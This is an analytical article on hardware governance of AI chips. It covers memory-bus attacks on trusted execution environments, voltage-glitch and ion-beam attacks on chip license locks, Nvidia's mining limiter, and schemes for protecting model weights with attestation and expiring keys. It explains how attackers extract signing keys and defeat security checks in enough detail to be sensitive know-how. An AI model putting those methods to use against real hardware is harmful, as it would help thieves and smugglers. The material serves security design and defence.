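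Both attacks worked on servers with DDR4 memory, an older type. TEE.fail, which the WireTap team disclosed on October 28, 2025, works on current servers with DDR5. Chuang and colleagues used it to recover the key that sits above the attestation key in Intel's system from a processor that Intel rated fully trusted and up to date.

The calculation that gives this key away is an elliptic-curve signature. For each signature the processor picks a secret one-time number *k*, and the published signature contains two numbers, *r* and *s*. If *h* is the hash of the message, *d* the private key and *n* a public constant, then

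*s* = (*h* + *rd*) / *k* (mod *n*)

and anyone who learns *k* can rearrange this to get

*d* = (*sk* − *h*) / *r* (mod *n*)

To compute *r*, the program uses a few bits of *k* at a time to choose which entry to read from a table in memory. The interposer shows which encrypted entry the program read. The researchers learned *k*, and therefore *d*, from one signature.

In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues attacked enclaves through the memory bus by watching which addresses a program used, with equipment that they estimated cost about $170,000 (*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*). Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with tweezers and simple soldering irons. Schneier, in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a report that the attack takes three minutes and requires control of the operating system, while the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation,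 and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives about 15 minutes. The difference hardly matters to someone who has stolen the server, and they can install any operating system on it.

| Attack | Target | Access needed | Equipment | Secret obtained | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KeeLoq, remote | Car and garage remotes | The remote | Oscilloscope | That remote's key | Cipher hardware that hides its power use |
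| KeeLoq, receiver | Garage-door receivers | Any receiver of that make | Oscilloscope | Manufacturer key | Constant timing; no shared key in receivers |
| SafeNet, 2019 | Bank security module | Commands to the module | Emulator and a computer | All stored secrets | Corrected firmware |
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Memory slot | Under $1,000 | SGX attestation key | New memory encryption |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Memory slot | About $50 | SGX provisioning key | New memory encryption |
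| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Memory slot and operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel's certification key; signing keys inside AMD virtual machines | New memory encryption; approved locations |

### The vendors' replies and Nvidia's attestation

Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. After the first two attacks, Intel confirmed that both methods could reach SGX attestation keys and that SGX is not meant to prevent such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that position and listed the newly affected processors, including the Xeon 6. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) stated that AMD did not plan any mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel told the researchers that a microcode update cannot change the encryption circuit, so existing processors will always be vulnerable.

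The TEEs in server processors are designed for guarded data centers, so a lock against theft should not keep its checking secret in one.

TEE.fail also undermined attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, although Chuang and colleagues did not extract a key from a GPU. They forged the processor's report and combined it with a genuine report from an Nvidia GPU in a different computer. With the processor's report forged, nothing tied the GPU's report to the machine doing the work. They ran two applications this way, including a front end for a language model, without any protection and still passed Nvidia's confidential-computing check.

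This trick would not defeat a license check, because each license names one GPU. It is a much bigger problem for someone who releases secret data to any machine with a valid report. The bus attack is also hard to repeat on an accelerator, because the main memory sits inside the same package as the chip, with no slot for an interposer.

By 2026, several projects that had relied on TEEs were responding to bus attacks by adding checks that a machine is in a secure cloud facility, or by accepting only specific processors known to be in one, according to Chuang and colleagues. They expect these attacks to remain practical for the foreseeable future.

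### How far the remedies go

Each chip should at least have its own secret. This limits the damage to one device and makes destructive methods pointless, because a thief who dissolves the package and slices the chip to read its fuses learns a secret that unlocks only the chip they have just destroyed. If the chips shared a secret, destroying one would let the thief unlock all the others. Designers have been slow to learn this from KeeLoq. TEE.fail reports that Secret, a blockchain network valued at $57 million, gave every participating node the same master key, and that attacking a single node exposed the whole network's confidential data.

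An issuer that doesn't want to store millions of secrets can derive them from a master secret *M*. For a chip with device number *d*,

*K*<sub>*d*</sub> = HMAC(*M*, *d*)

The chip stores *K*<sub>*d*</sub> and never receives *M*, and reading *K*<sub>*d*</sub> doesn't help a thief find *M*. KeeLoq's receivers needed the master key to accept new remotes on their own, but an accelerator takes commands from only one issuer and doesn't need it. Deriving keys from *M* saves little storage, since independent random 256-bit keys for a million chips take up 32 megabytes, or 320 gigabytes with 10,000 keys per chip. Random keys avoid creating a master secret whose theft would expose every chip, so they are the better choice unless the issuer has a strong reason to avoid a database. In either case, the factory should receive only the keys for the chips it is making.

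Putting many secrets on each chip multiplies the work of extracting them, but the benefit depends on how hard each one is to extract. The following table assumes that a block accepts one license attempt per second, as in Petrie's shared-bits design, and that the attacker measures one block at a time. The trace counts come from KeeLoq and are not estimates for an accelerator.

| Traces needed per secret | One secret | 10,000 secrets |
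|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 second | 2.8 hours |
| 10 | 10 seconds | 28 hours |
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 3.2 years |

An attacker whose probes could separate the signals of 100 blocks would finish the last case in less than two weeks. Packing the blocks closely together would make their signals harder to separate, but would also make it easier to image many sets of fuses at once. Thousands of secrets would therefore make extraction too slow for a commercial smuggler if they are well protected, but may delay an attacker by only a day per chip if they are badly protected.

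The table also shows why countermeasures against side channels matter even when every chip has many secrets. Petrie recommends circuits that run in constant time and keep their power use and emissions steady. Constant timing would have stopped the single-trace attack on KeeLoq, but a countermeasure covers only the signals its designer considered. TEE.fail extracted signing keys from an AMD virtual machine even though the signature program ran in constant time, because the program's memory traffic still leaked information. Keeping the whole calculation inside one small circuit removes that traffic.

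Public-key checking remains the best remedy for the license check itself, because the chip then holds no secret that a thief could extract and use to forge licenses. The thief must instead alter the chip or make it malfunction, and repeat the attack on every chip. A chip that also has backup blocks with shared secrets should not run on those blocks' approval alone.

### The secret that remains

A chip that uses public-key licenses usually still contains the private attestation key that signs its reports and its replies to location checks. An attacker can try to extract this key with any method that works on a checking secret, and for some purposes the key is more useful than a checking secret.

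Individual keys give less protection here. TEE.fail recovered the key of one processor, but the researchers could use it to sign a report for any machine, because verifiers accepted any processor that Intel had certified. The researchers forged a report with nonsensical contents, and it passed at Intel's highest level of trust. A thief can even destroy an accelerator by slicing it up to get its attestation key, then use an ordinary computer to impersonate it.

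An issuer can limit the harm by approving individual chips instead of every chip of a given make, and by removing a chip from the approved list as soon as its owner reports it stolen. It should also investigate when two sites report the same identity. An attacker who extracts a key and keeps that secret will get past all of these checks, so the issuer has to treat a signed report as evidence rather than proof.

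The value of a false report depends on what the issuer gives out in return. A license works only on the chip it names, so a smuggler who wants to hide the location of 10,000 accelerators has to extract 10,000 attestation keys and keep every chip working. If the issuer answers a valid report with the decryption key for a model's weights, one extracted attestation key may be enough to obtain it.

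## Defeating the check without learning a secret

A chip that checks licenses with a public key holds nothing a thief could use to forge a license. But the thief can still change what the chip checks or stop it from checking. The designer no longer has to keep the key secret, but has to stop anyone from altering the key, the comparison, the meter or the record of used licenses.

The table pairs each kind of interference with its main defense. Most of the defenses come from Petrie's two designs.

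| What the thief does | Main defense |
|---|---|
| Replaces the verification key | Put the key in the chip's wiring or in signed firmware |
| Makes the chip skip the comparison | Check repeatedly and detect faults |
| Stops or resets the meter | Use several meters and discard the allowance if they disagree |
| Replays a used license | Require a fresh nonce or a counter that only rises |
| Restores firmware from before the lock | Keep a one-way record of the oldest permitted version |
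| Runs work on circuits that have no gate | Audit the layout so that every path crosses several gates |
| Cuts or rewires the circuits | Use many gates, each mixed with working logic |
| Plants a flaw before the factory makes the chip | Audit the design and take apart a sample of finished chips |

The key is the easiest of these to protect. Petrie prefers to wire it into the circuit rather than write it into antifuses after manufacture, when someone could write the wrong key by accident or on purpose. A thief who can't replace the key can still try to make the chip ignore it.

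### Skipping the comparison

A voltage glitch is a very short disturbance of a chip's power supply. It can make a processor store a wrong value or skip an instruction, including the one that rejects a bad signature. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) describes such an attack on the Tegra X2, an Nvidia processor found in Tesla and Mercedes-Benz cars. Like the H100, the Tegra X2 is supposed to start only with signed firmware.

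The researchers found a hidden start-up mode that Nvidia used for testing. In this mode the chip ran any program it received, without checking a signature. On the chips Nvidia sold, the start-up code read a set of fuses that marked the test mode as off, then continued normally. The researchers timed their glitch to disrupt this step. An automated search ran for about eight hours before it first succeeded. Once they had narrowed down the timing, they could enter the test mode in less than ten seconds, and usually in less than two. They then ran their own code with the highest privileges and read out the decryption keys for later stages of start-up.

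The researchers used a glitch to get past the Tegra chip's check without knowing any key. They say that a small added circuit could repeat the glitch every time the chip starts, and that Nvidia could not easily fix the flaw with an update. In 2024, Petrie expected physical attacks on a firmware lock to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. The Tegra result weakens that expectation, because each repeat took only seconds after the long initial search. The result may not apply to accelerators, which draw far more power and may be harder to disturb precisely. Nvidia told the researchers that all its newer Tegra chips contain countermeasures.

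Most glitches fail. The survey *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2021) gives success rates of 0.01% and 0.27% for glitches aimed at two instructions that load data from memory. At one attempt a second, even the lower rate gives a success about every three hours. Bittner and colleagues argue that the number of attempts per second can matter more than the success rate. A glitch that works 1% of the time at 100 attempts a second succeeds about once a second, while one that works 10% of the time at three attempts a second succeeds about once every 3.3 seconds.

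The defenses either detect the glitch or make a single error harmless. Nvidia has patented a detector that uses circuits on one power supply to monitor the voltage of another. Programmers can make the chip repeat the check, count its steps to detect a skipped one, and represent "yes" and "no" with numbers that differ in many bits, so that one flipped bit can't turn a refusal into approval. Bittner and colleagues found most of these programming defenses in leaked code for a revised version of the older Tegra X1, but not in the X2. They advise combining detection and redundancy because neither stops every glitch. Covering the power connections with hard resin or metal shielding also slows an attacker down, but someone determined to open a single device could move the chip to their own circuit board.

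### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia has already tried to restrict what buyers could do with its chips. In early 2021, people were buying its gaming cards to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that then paid them for running a repetitive calculation. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that the driver for the new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and roughly halve the mining speed. According to *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*, Nvidia said users could not remove the limiter because of a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware.

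Within a month, Nvidia accidentally disabled the GeForce RTX 3060's Ethereum mining limiter itself. In March it gave developers and Windows testers a driver, version 470.05, that lacked part of the limiter. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* quotes the company's explanation that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development". The handshake worked as designed, and the card accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it.

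Nvidia withdrew the driver, but it had no expiration date and too many people already had copies (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*). The damage was limited because the driver ran only on Windows, while large miners preferred Linux, and because some of its other checks for mining still worked.

In May, Nvidia introduced revised cards whose firmware refused any driver below a minimum version, which was 466.71 for three of the models (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*). This is a form of rollback protection, but it excludes a bad release only if the minimum is set above that release. The faulty driver was version 470.05, so the minimum alone would not have blocked it. Nvidia released few technical details, and the new cards may have rejected that driver in some other way. The reduced speed also applied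 only to newly made, labeled cards, not to those people had already bought, according to NVIDIA's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*.

Miners then defeated the revised limiter with software. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* reports that NiceHash, a mining company, had recovered 70% of full speed by August 2021 and later reached 100% on all but two of the limited models. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (2022) dates the full unlock to early May 2022 and reports that NiceHash soon afterward reached 90% on the remaining two, which had a newer version of the limiter. Other miners got full use of their cards by mining Ethereum and a second currency at the same time, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series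 GPUs* (2022). Ethereum stopped paying for mining in September 2022. About a month later, PC Gamer tested a new driver and found the limiter gone, with a card's mining speed up from 75 to 103 million hashes a second.

In February 2022, a hacking group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and threatened to publish stolen files unless the company removed the limiter. The files it leaked included two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign drivers and other programs (Windows Central's *Leaked NVIDIA data is being used to bypass Windows security*). Both had expired, but ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* reports that Windows could still load software signed with them. Criminals used the certificates to disguise malware. A thief with the key that signs an accelerator's firmware could sign a version with no license check.

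### What a firmware license lock should learn

Some of the limiter's weaknesses would not affect a license lock. The limiter had to distinguish mining from other work, so miners could use the rest of the card's capacity for work the limiter allowed. A chip without a license does no work, so this workaround would fail. The later software unlocks are therefore weak evidence against a license lock.

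The March driver is much stronger evidence, because a firmware lock relies on the same kind of signature. Petrie warned that a chip will load any signed firmware at or above its recorded minimum version, so a chip that never updates past a faulty release can keep using that release indefinitely. Raising the minimum after a theft doesn't help, because the thief won't install the update.

A thief can also wait for the manufacturer to sign a faulty firmware version by accident. A chip stolen in 2026 would accept a faulty version signed in 2028, since the signature would be genuine and the version number higher. The manufacturer would have to avoid such mistakes for as long as the chip was worth using. One remedy is for the chip to install new firmware only if the issuer permits it in a signed message that names that chip. The issuer would refuse permission for stolen chips, so they would keep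 the firmware they had when they were taken.

Both cases involved code that Nvidia had written for its own use. The Tegra X2 still contained a factory test mode, and the March driver contained an internal development feature. A manufacturer should sign internal versions with a separate key that only its test chips accept, and should not sell chips with test modes that skip the license check. Keeping the license check in a small program that ordinary updates do not replace would also make it harder for a hurried team to omit the check.

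The limiter also shows that a fairly small reward can attract a lot of effort. Smith estimated that mining on an RTX 3060 without the limiter earned a profit of about $5 a day, so the limiter cost miners perhaps half of that per card. A $35,000 accelerator would give attackers a much stronger reason to persist.

### Cutting into the chip

Petrie argues that building thousands of security blocks into each chip reverses the attacker's usual advantage of having to succeed only once, because a thief would have to defeat every block without damaging the chip.

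The argument is strongest against someone who tries to rewire the chip. The usual tool is a focused ion beam, which cuts and deposits material at a scale of nanometers. According to an estimate in an online forum, renting one from a university laboratory costs $100 to $350 an hour, each edit takes less than an hour, and preparing a chip takes about a day. At one edit per block, unlocking a chip with 1,000 blocks would take up to 1,000 hours of machine time, which would cost $100,000 at the lowest rate and $350,000 at the highest. This calculation and the others in the rest of this section do not come from Petrie or the forum.

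Cost alone would not rule out the attack, since the low estimate is less than the roughly $137,500 that a B300 accelerator sells for on the black market in China. The figures are also upper limits. If an edit took six minutes, 1,000 edits would cost $10,000 to $35,000. Time is a bigger obstacle for a large operation. At an hour per edit, one chip would occupy a machine nonstop for six weeks, and 10,000 chips would take more than 1,100 machine-years.

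Accidental damage may be the biggest obstacle to editing the chip. If each edit has a 99.9% chance of leaving the chip working, only 37% of chips survive 1,000 edits. At 99%, about one in 23,000 does. Petrie places the license transistors beside working ones to make such damage more likely, and would also give each block redundant counters so that one edit isn't enough. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes editing thousands of chips one by one as economically implausible even for a government.

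The claim that current chips are too finely built to edit at all is less certain. Petrie claims that most ion beams are too coarse for processes below 7 nanometers, but the study he cites covers the limits of the common gallium beams on a 14-nanometer process. The forum estimate's author replied that gallium beams can edit chips down to about 7 nanometers, and that helium beams can reach 1 or 2 nanometers at three to five times the cost. At those prices, 1,000 edits would cost at most $300,000 to $1.75 million.

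The name of a process is also a poor guide to whether a beam can edit the chip. Neighboring wires on a "5-nanometer" chip are tens of nanometers apart, so a 7-nanometer beam might be fine enough for some edits. An attacker could also work from the back of the chip, where no wiring covers the transistors on most current designs, though manufacturers are starting to move power wiring there, which would obstruct the beam. Neither Petrie nor the forum author cites anyone who has rewired a current accelerator, so a designer should rely on the number of edits required and the risk of damaging the chip, and treat the small features as extra protection.

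An easier option for a government with access to the chip's designers or factory is to insert a hidden flaw that disables every block in every chip of a production run, however many blocks there are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this as the more serious threat from governments. Petrie recommends auditing the final design, then taking apart and imaging a random sample of finished chips. If 1% of the chips contained the flaw, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one flawed chip, though inspectors would still have to recognize the flaw among billions of transistors.

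### Whether the blocks fail independently

Ion beams work on one spot at a time, but a voltage glitch can reach every block on the same power supply at once. Petrie argues that glitches are usually unreliable even against a single mechanism, and that a thief would have to glitch thousands of separate circuits. If a glitch has a 1% chance of making a block accept a forged license, and the chip has 1,000 blocks, the chance of opening all of them in one attempt is 0.01<sup>1000</sup>, or effectively zero.

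The thief does not have to open them all in one attempt, however. A block that wrongly accepts a license adds the allowance written in it, and the thief can write in a very large one. That block then stays open while the thief keeps trying the others. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt opens a given block, *n* the number of blocks and *t* the number of attempts so far. If the blocks fail independently, the expected number still shut is

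*n*(1 − *p*)<sup>*t*</sup>

This falls to one block after about (ln *n*) / *p* attempts, where ln is the natural logarithm. Waiting for the last block to open takes slightly longer, on average about

(ln *n* + 0.58) / *p*

With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 1,000, this comes to about 750 attempts, or less than 13 minutes at one attempt a second. Ten times as many blocks would add only about four minutes.

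The next table compares this with other ways in which the blocks might fail, again with a 1% chance per attempt.

| How the blocks fail | Attempts for 1,000 blocks | Attempts for 10,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| All respond identically, so one success opens them all | 100 | 100 |
| Each attempt reaches every block, and opened blocks stay open | 750 | 980 |
| Each attempt reaches one block, and opened blocks stay open | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
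| All must open in the same attempt | 10<sup>2,000</sup> | 10<sup>20,000</sup> |

The case in the first row is a danger if the blocks are exact copies that share a power supply, because a glitch that defeats one may defeat them all. The third row is closer to an attack with a laser aimed at a small area. At one attempt a second, that attack would take about 28 hours for 1,000 blocks or 12 days for 10,000. Petrie assumes something like the last row, which applies only if the thief can't keep earlier successes.

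The 1% is an assumption, since nobody has built a complete block to test. At the survey's lower rate of 0.01%, the second row would rise to about 75,000 attempts for 1,000 blocks, or 21 hours. That is still worthwhile for an expensive chip, especially if a machine does the work unattended.

### Taking back the thief's progress

The most useful defenses therefore shut blocks that have already opened, as Petrie's glitch detectors do. If each attempt has a chance *d* of resetting an open block, the share of blocks open at any moment settles at

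*p* / (*p* + *d*)

With *p* at 1%, a detector that catches only one glitch in ten keeps about 91% of the blocks shut. It doesn't have to be very good, because each time the thief retries a block is another chance to detect a glitch.

A stricter design would clear every block on the chip when any one detector fires. The thief would then have to open every block in one attempt or escape every detector. If 1,000 independent detectors each catch one glitch in ten, the chance that a glitch escapes them all is about 10<sup>−46</sup>. However, one false alarm would stop the whole chip until its lawful owner obtained new licenses. The detectors also have to be independent. Bittner and colleagues caution that some glitches may cause errors without triggering a particular detector, and 1,000 copies of that detector would all miss the same glitch.

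Any loss of power also shuts the blocks. In the Tegra attack, the researchers restarted the chip for each attempt. On a chip with security blocks, a restart would erase all earlier successes, so any glitch that crashed the chip badly enough to require a restart would erase them too. If 1% of attempts caused such a crash, the thief would have about a one in 1,900 chance of completing 750 attempts without a restart.

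Limiting what the thief gains from each success also helps. Each block could have a counter too small to hold more than a day's allowance, whatever number the license contains, and could wait ten minutes between license attempts. The thief would then get 144 attempts a day on each block, and if *p* is 1%, about 235 of the 1,000 blocks would be shut at any time. A lawful owner would lose at most ten minutes after a failed delivery. Restarting the chip to skip the wait would shut every open block.

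Petrie also suggests varying when each block makes its critical checks, and expects this to prevent synchronized attacks. Random timing alone would only slow them. If each block picks one of 100 moments at random and a glitch covers one of them, *p* falls from 1% to 0.01%, so the thief needs 75,000 attempts instead of 750. Random timing is much more effective when combined with detectors, because each of those attempts risks resetting the blocks already open. At *p* = 0.01% and *d* = 10%, only about one block in 1,000 is open at any moment.

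Using different block designs protects against the attack in the first row of the table. If a chip has five designs and each needs its own glitch, a thief who can find all five and keep every success needs only about five times as long. The larger benefit is that one design may have no working glitch. If that design controls a fifth of the essential circuits, the chip remains useless. Petrie also suggests making several physical layouts from the same logical design, which should make each version respond differently to a disturbance.

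*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* doubts that all these protections fit within Petrie's 40,000 transistors per block, but he could make the blocks larger if he used fewer of them. Three thousand blocks of 120,000 transistors would take up less of the chip than 10,000 blocks of 40,000. A thief whose glitch reaches every block would then need only about 12% fewer attempts, and even a weak detector would more than make up for that. The change would help a thief with an ion beam more, because his work falls in direct proportion to the number of blocks, but 3,000 edits per chip would still destroy most chips unless nearly every edit succeeded. A manufacturer could settle much of this by building a test chip with a few dozen blocks and measuring how often one glitch opens several of them together and how often the detectors register it.

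## Disabling stolen model weights

The owner of a model cannot remotely disable its weights once a thief can read them outside protected hardware. Unlike a stolen chip, which needs a new license periodically, a readable copy of the weights needs no further authorization. The owner therefore has to act while the thief still needs a key to read the file.

### Releasing the key for a short time

The most promising scheme keeps the weights encrypted everywhere except inside approved accelerators, and gives those accelerators the key for only a few hours or days at a time:

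1. The owner encrypts the weights with a random key, then stores and ships only the encrypted file.
2. When an operator loads the model, the accelerator creates a fresh pair of keys in protected memory. It signs a report containing its device number, its firmware version, a hash of the program it is running, the public half of the new pair, and a nonce from the issuer.
3. The issuer checks the signature and nonce, compares the firmware and program with the approved versions, and looks for the device number on a *revocation list* of stolen or compromised chips.
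4. If everything passes, the issuer encrypts the weight key with the public key from the report and sends it back with an expiration time.
5. The accelerator recovers the weight key, decrypts the weights inside protected memory, and runs the model.
6. At the expiration time, the accelerator erases the weight key and the decrypted weights, unless the issuer has renewed its permission.

The report must include the new public key so that only the accelerator that made it can open the issuer's reply. Otherwise, a thief could forward a genuine report from an approved machine and have the weight key sent to a different one. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) traces this safeguard to Knauth and colleagues, who in 2018 combined attestation with TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. *Amulet* (2025) uses a similar sequence, as far as the decryption step,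 to protect models on customers' own devices. The revocation list and the expiration time serve the same purpose as chip licenses by letting the issuer refuse the next request.

| Stage | What a thief could take | What it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Storage and delivery | The encrypted file | Nothing without the weight key |
| Attestation | The signed report | Nothing, unless the thief can also forge reports |
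| Key delivery | The encrypted weight key | Nothing without the private key in protected memory |
| Running the model | The weight key or the decrypted weights, if the thief can read protected memory | The whole model, permanently |
| After expiry | The accelerator and the encrypted file | Nothing, if the accelerator erased everything |

Erasing only the key would achieve little, because the decrypted weights would still be in memory. Erasure also depends on a clock or meter in a machine the thief may control, and the issuer can't confirm that it happened. Cutting the power erases the memory more reliably, unless the thief chills it first. Expiry therefore matters mostly when a thief keeps the machines running, as in a seized data center.

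A short expiration time limits how long that thief has to find a way into protected memory, but gives little protection once they find one. At two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes and one with 405 billion takes up 810. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy the smaller model in 13 seconds and the larger in 11 minutes, so even a key that expired every hour would expire too late.

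The decrypted weights are also easy to find in memory. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that common software for running models keeps the weights in large, unbroken blocks and reads them repeatedly in a predictable order. It proposes splitting up the weights and shuffling them, so that someone who copies the raw memory gets the pieces out of order. This would slow a thief down, but a thief who also found the record of where each piece belongs could reassemble them.

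Who holds the key affects whether the issuer can withhold it. According to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, RAND's requirements for security level 4, the second highest of five, include encrypting the weights with a key that the protected hardware generates and never releases. Nobody can then steal the key from the issuer, but hardware that permanently holds its own key can keep decrypting the weights after a theft. A designer could instead compute the weight key from two parts, one that never leaves the accelerator and one that the issuer releases for short periods. A thief would need both parts, and the issuer could still refuse to send its part.

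### One extraction frees every copy

A thief has to unlock every stolen chip, but has to extract the weights only once. In the cost test for chips, an attack with fixed cost *F* and cost *c* per chip pays if *F* + *nc* < *nV*, where *n* is the number of chips and *V* the value of each. If a readable copy of the model is worth *M* to the thief, an attack on the weights pays if

*F* + *c* < *M*

Raising the cost per chip, the designer's best defense against chip theft, is nearly useless here because the number of chips no longer appears. With the earlier illustrative figures of $20 million for *F* and $25,000 for *V*, and with *c* at $100,000, unlocking stolen chips would lose money at any scale, but extracting a model would pay if the thief valued it at more than $20.1 million. Leading models cost far more than that to develop, although a thief who couldn't sell one openly might get much less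 for it.

Large models run on several accelerators, and each holds only part of the weights. A thief may therefore have to break into eight accelerators instead of one, which raises the cost in this example from $20.1 million to $20.8 million.

The asymmetry also makes it risky to keep the weights in many places. If each of *m* servers has a chance *q* of losing the weights in a year, and the servers fail independently, the chance of losing the model is

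1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*m*</sup>

If each server has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 10% for 100 servers and 63% for 1,000. For an owner worried about stolen chips, the same odds would mean losing an average of one server in 1,000 each year. As elsiejang1 points out, the weights are only as safe as the weakest chip or data center that handles them. Anthropic, for example, trains and runs its models on Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, which have different protections.

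### What companies have deployed and what they plan

Nvidia sells hardware that can carry out much of the key-release scheme. The table is based mainly on elsiejang1's survey of accelerators from around the start of 2026.

| Hardware | Protection for weights in use | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | Access controls on the GPU's memory | Confidential computing since July 2023; generally available in 2024 |
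| Nvidia Blackwell | Adds encrypted traffic between GPUs | Available |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | Encrypts every connection in a rack of 72 GPUs | Announced in January 2026 |
| AMD Instinct | Encrypted link to a protected area of the main processor; no protected area on the GPU itself | Available with suitable AMD processors |
| Google TPU; Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | No documented memory encryption on the chip | No native support documented |

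*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how these protections work together on a Blackwell system. The main processor and the GPU each produce an attestation report. The GPU releases its session keys, which protect data moving through the machine, only after both reports and their certificates pass verification. Nvidia's hardware supplies the attestation and protected memory, but the model's owner still has to run a service that holds the weight key, keeps a revocation list and can refuse renewals.

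HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (2026) reports that Vera Rubin began shipping in August 2026, but customers may not have turned on its protections. A December 2025 study by the Confidential Computing Consortium and the research firm IDC, summarized by VentureBeat, found that 18% of organizations used confidential computing in production, 57% were running pilots, and 84% had difficulty validating attestation, the step an issuer would rely on before releasing a key. These figures cover all uses of confidential computing, most of which don't involve model weights.

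The products also have weaknesses that matter for theft. RAND's level 4 calls for protection against physical attack, and RAND noted in 2024 that GPUs did not yet provide it. The H100 restricts access to its memory but doesn't encrypt the contents. It also leaves some control messages unencrypted, and the timing of its memory transfers may leak information. Memory-bus attacks such as TEE.fail also threaten any design that relies on the main processor's report.

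The laboratories have mostly published designs and goals. In June 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, released a white paper on running models without exposing their weights. It assumes attackers control every machine in the system, including those that host the protected areas. In the preferred design, the accelerator receives encrypted weights, decrypts them internally and encrypts its outputs. The fallback for accelerators that can't do this is to connect them to a protected area on the main processor, but the paper acknowledges that this is not fully secure.

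In May 2024, OpenAI called for extending confidential computing to accelerators, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework listed TPUs with confidential computing as part of its highest security level. At a workshop in October 2025, a Google representative confirmed that TPUs did not yet support it. The two 2024 documents are good evidence that these laboratories take the idea seriously, but not that any laboratory protects its main models this way today, let alone with keys that expire.

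### Licenses for particular weights

An issuer could also license a chip to run only one model. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes how the issuer could identify the model a machine is running. A server program with published source code runs inside a protected environment, hashes the weights it loads, and adds the hash to the machine's attestation report. Anyone who has checked the source code can then trust the hash without seeing the weights.

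A license could contain the same hash, and the program would reject any file with a different one. A stolen accelerator with some of its allowance left would then run only the owner's model, which the thief couldn't use without the weight key. This check would also stop someone from running stolen weights on accelerators licensed for a different model.

The license has to name the models it permits. A list of forbidden models would be easy to evade, because changing one digit in one of a model's billions of weights completely changes its hash but not its behavior. Listing permitted models is practical for a company that serves a few finished models to customers, but not for training, which changes the weights at every step.

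This check is also easier to attack than Petrie's security blocks. A circuit multiplies numbers the same way whichever file they came from, so the lock depends on an approved program and on the attestation key used to authenticate that program.

### Locks inside the network

Several research groups have tried to get around the basic limit by changing the model itself so that even a readable copy gives wrong answers without a hardware key. Most have tested this on small image classifiers, often with CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, where random guessing is right 10% of the time.

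An early version was the Hardware Protected Neural Network (HPNN) of 2020. Its designers trained a model so that a secret key determined which internal values to flip from positive to negative. Retraining largely removed this protection. *Deep-Lock* (2020) cites results in which an attacker with the locked model and some training data raised the model's accuracy to 78.53% on the CIFAR-10 image set and 82.43% on a similar set of clothing pictures.

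Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, tried two approaches. In one, the *hard lock*, they encrypted or shuffled the weights using a fingerprint of the authorized hardware. Their test model, ResNet18, has a little over 10 million weights. It scored 95.4% on CIFAR-10 with the right fingerprint and 10% with any other fingerprint.

The strength of a hard lock depends on the fingerprint. One type of fingerprint is the number of clock cycles a GPU takes to do a series of additions, which gives at most 20 bits. At the speeds Clifford and colleagues measured, trying every possibility would take between 4 and 33 days on one processor, depending on how the weights were scrambled. A thief could avoid the search by buying a GPU with the same type of chip as the authorized one, since such cards often share a fingerprint. Fingerprints based on manufacturing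 differences in a GPU's memory have more than 256 bits and are impossible to guess, but they need correction for occasional reading errors. With any of these fingerprints, a hard lock is a form of encryption, because the authorized machine restores the ordinary weights when it loads the model. Anyone who copies the weights after that step has an unlocked model.

For a *soft lock*, the researchers trained the model to fail when someone ran it in a form suited to other hardware. One such form is a *pruned* model, in which some of the weights are set to zero to save work. The training minimized

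*L*<sub>1</sub> + λ(ε − *L*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

where *L*<sub>1</sub> is the model's error in the authorized form, *L*<sub>2</sub> is its error in the unauthorized form, ε is a large target for that second error, and λ sets how much the target matters. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, one locked ResNet18 scored 76% in the authorized form and about 1% with half its weights pruned. Retraining restored most of the lost accuracy within about five passes through the data. Locks against lighter pruning held up better, and retraining didn't bring those models back to the accuracy of an unlocked model.

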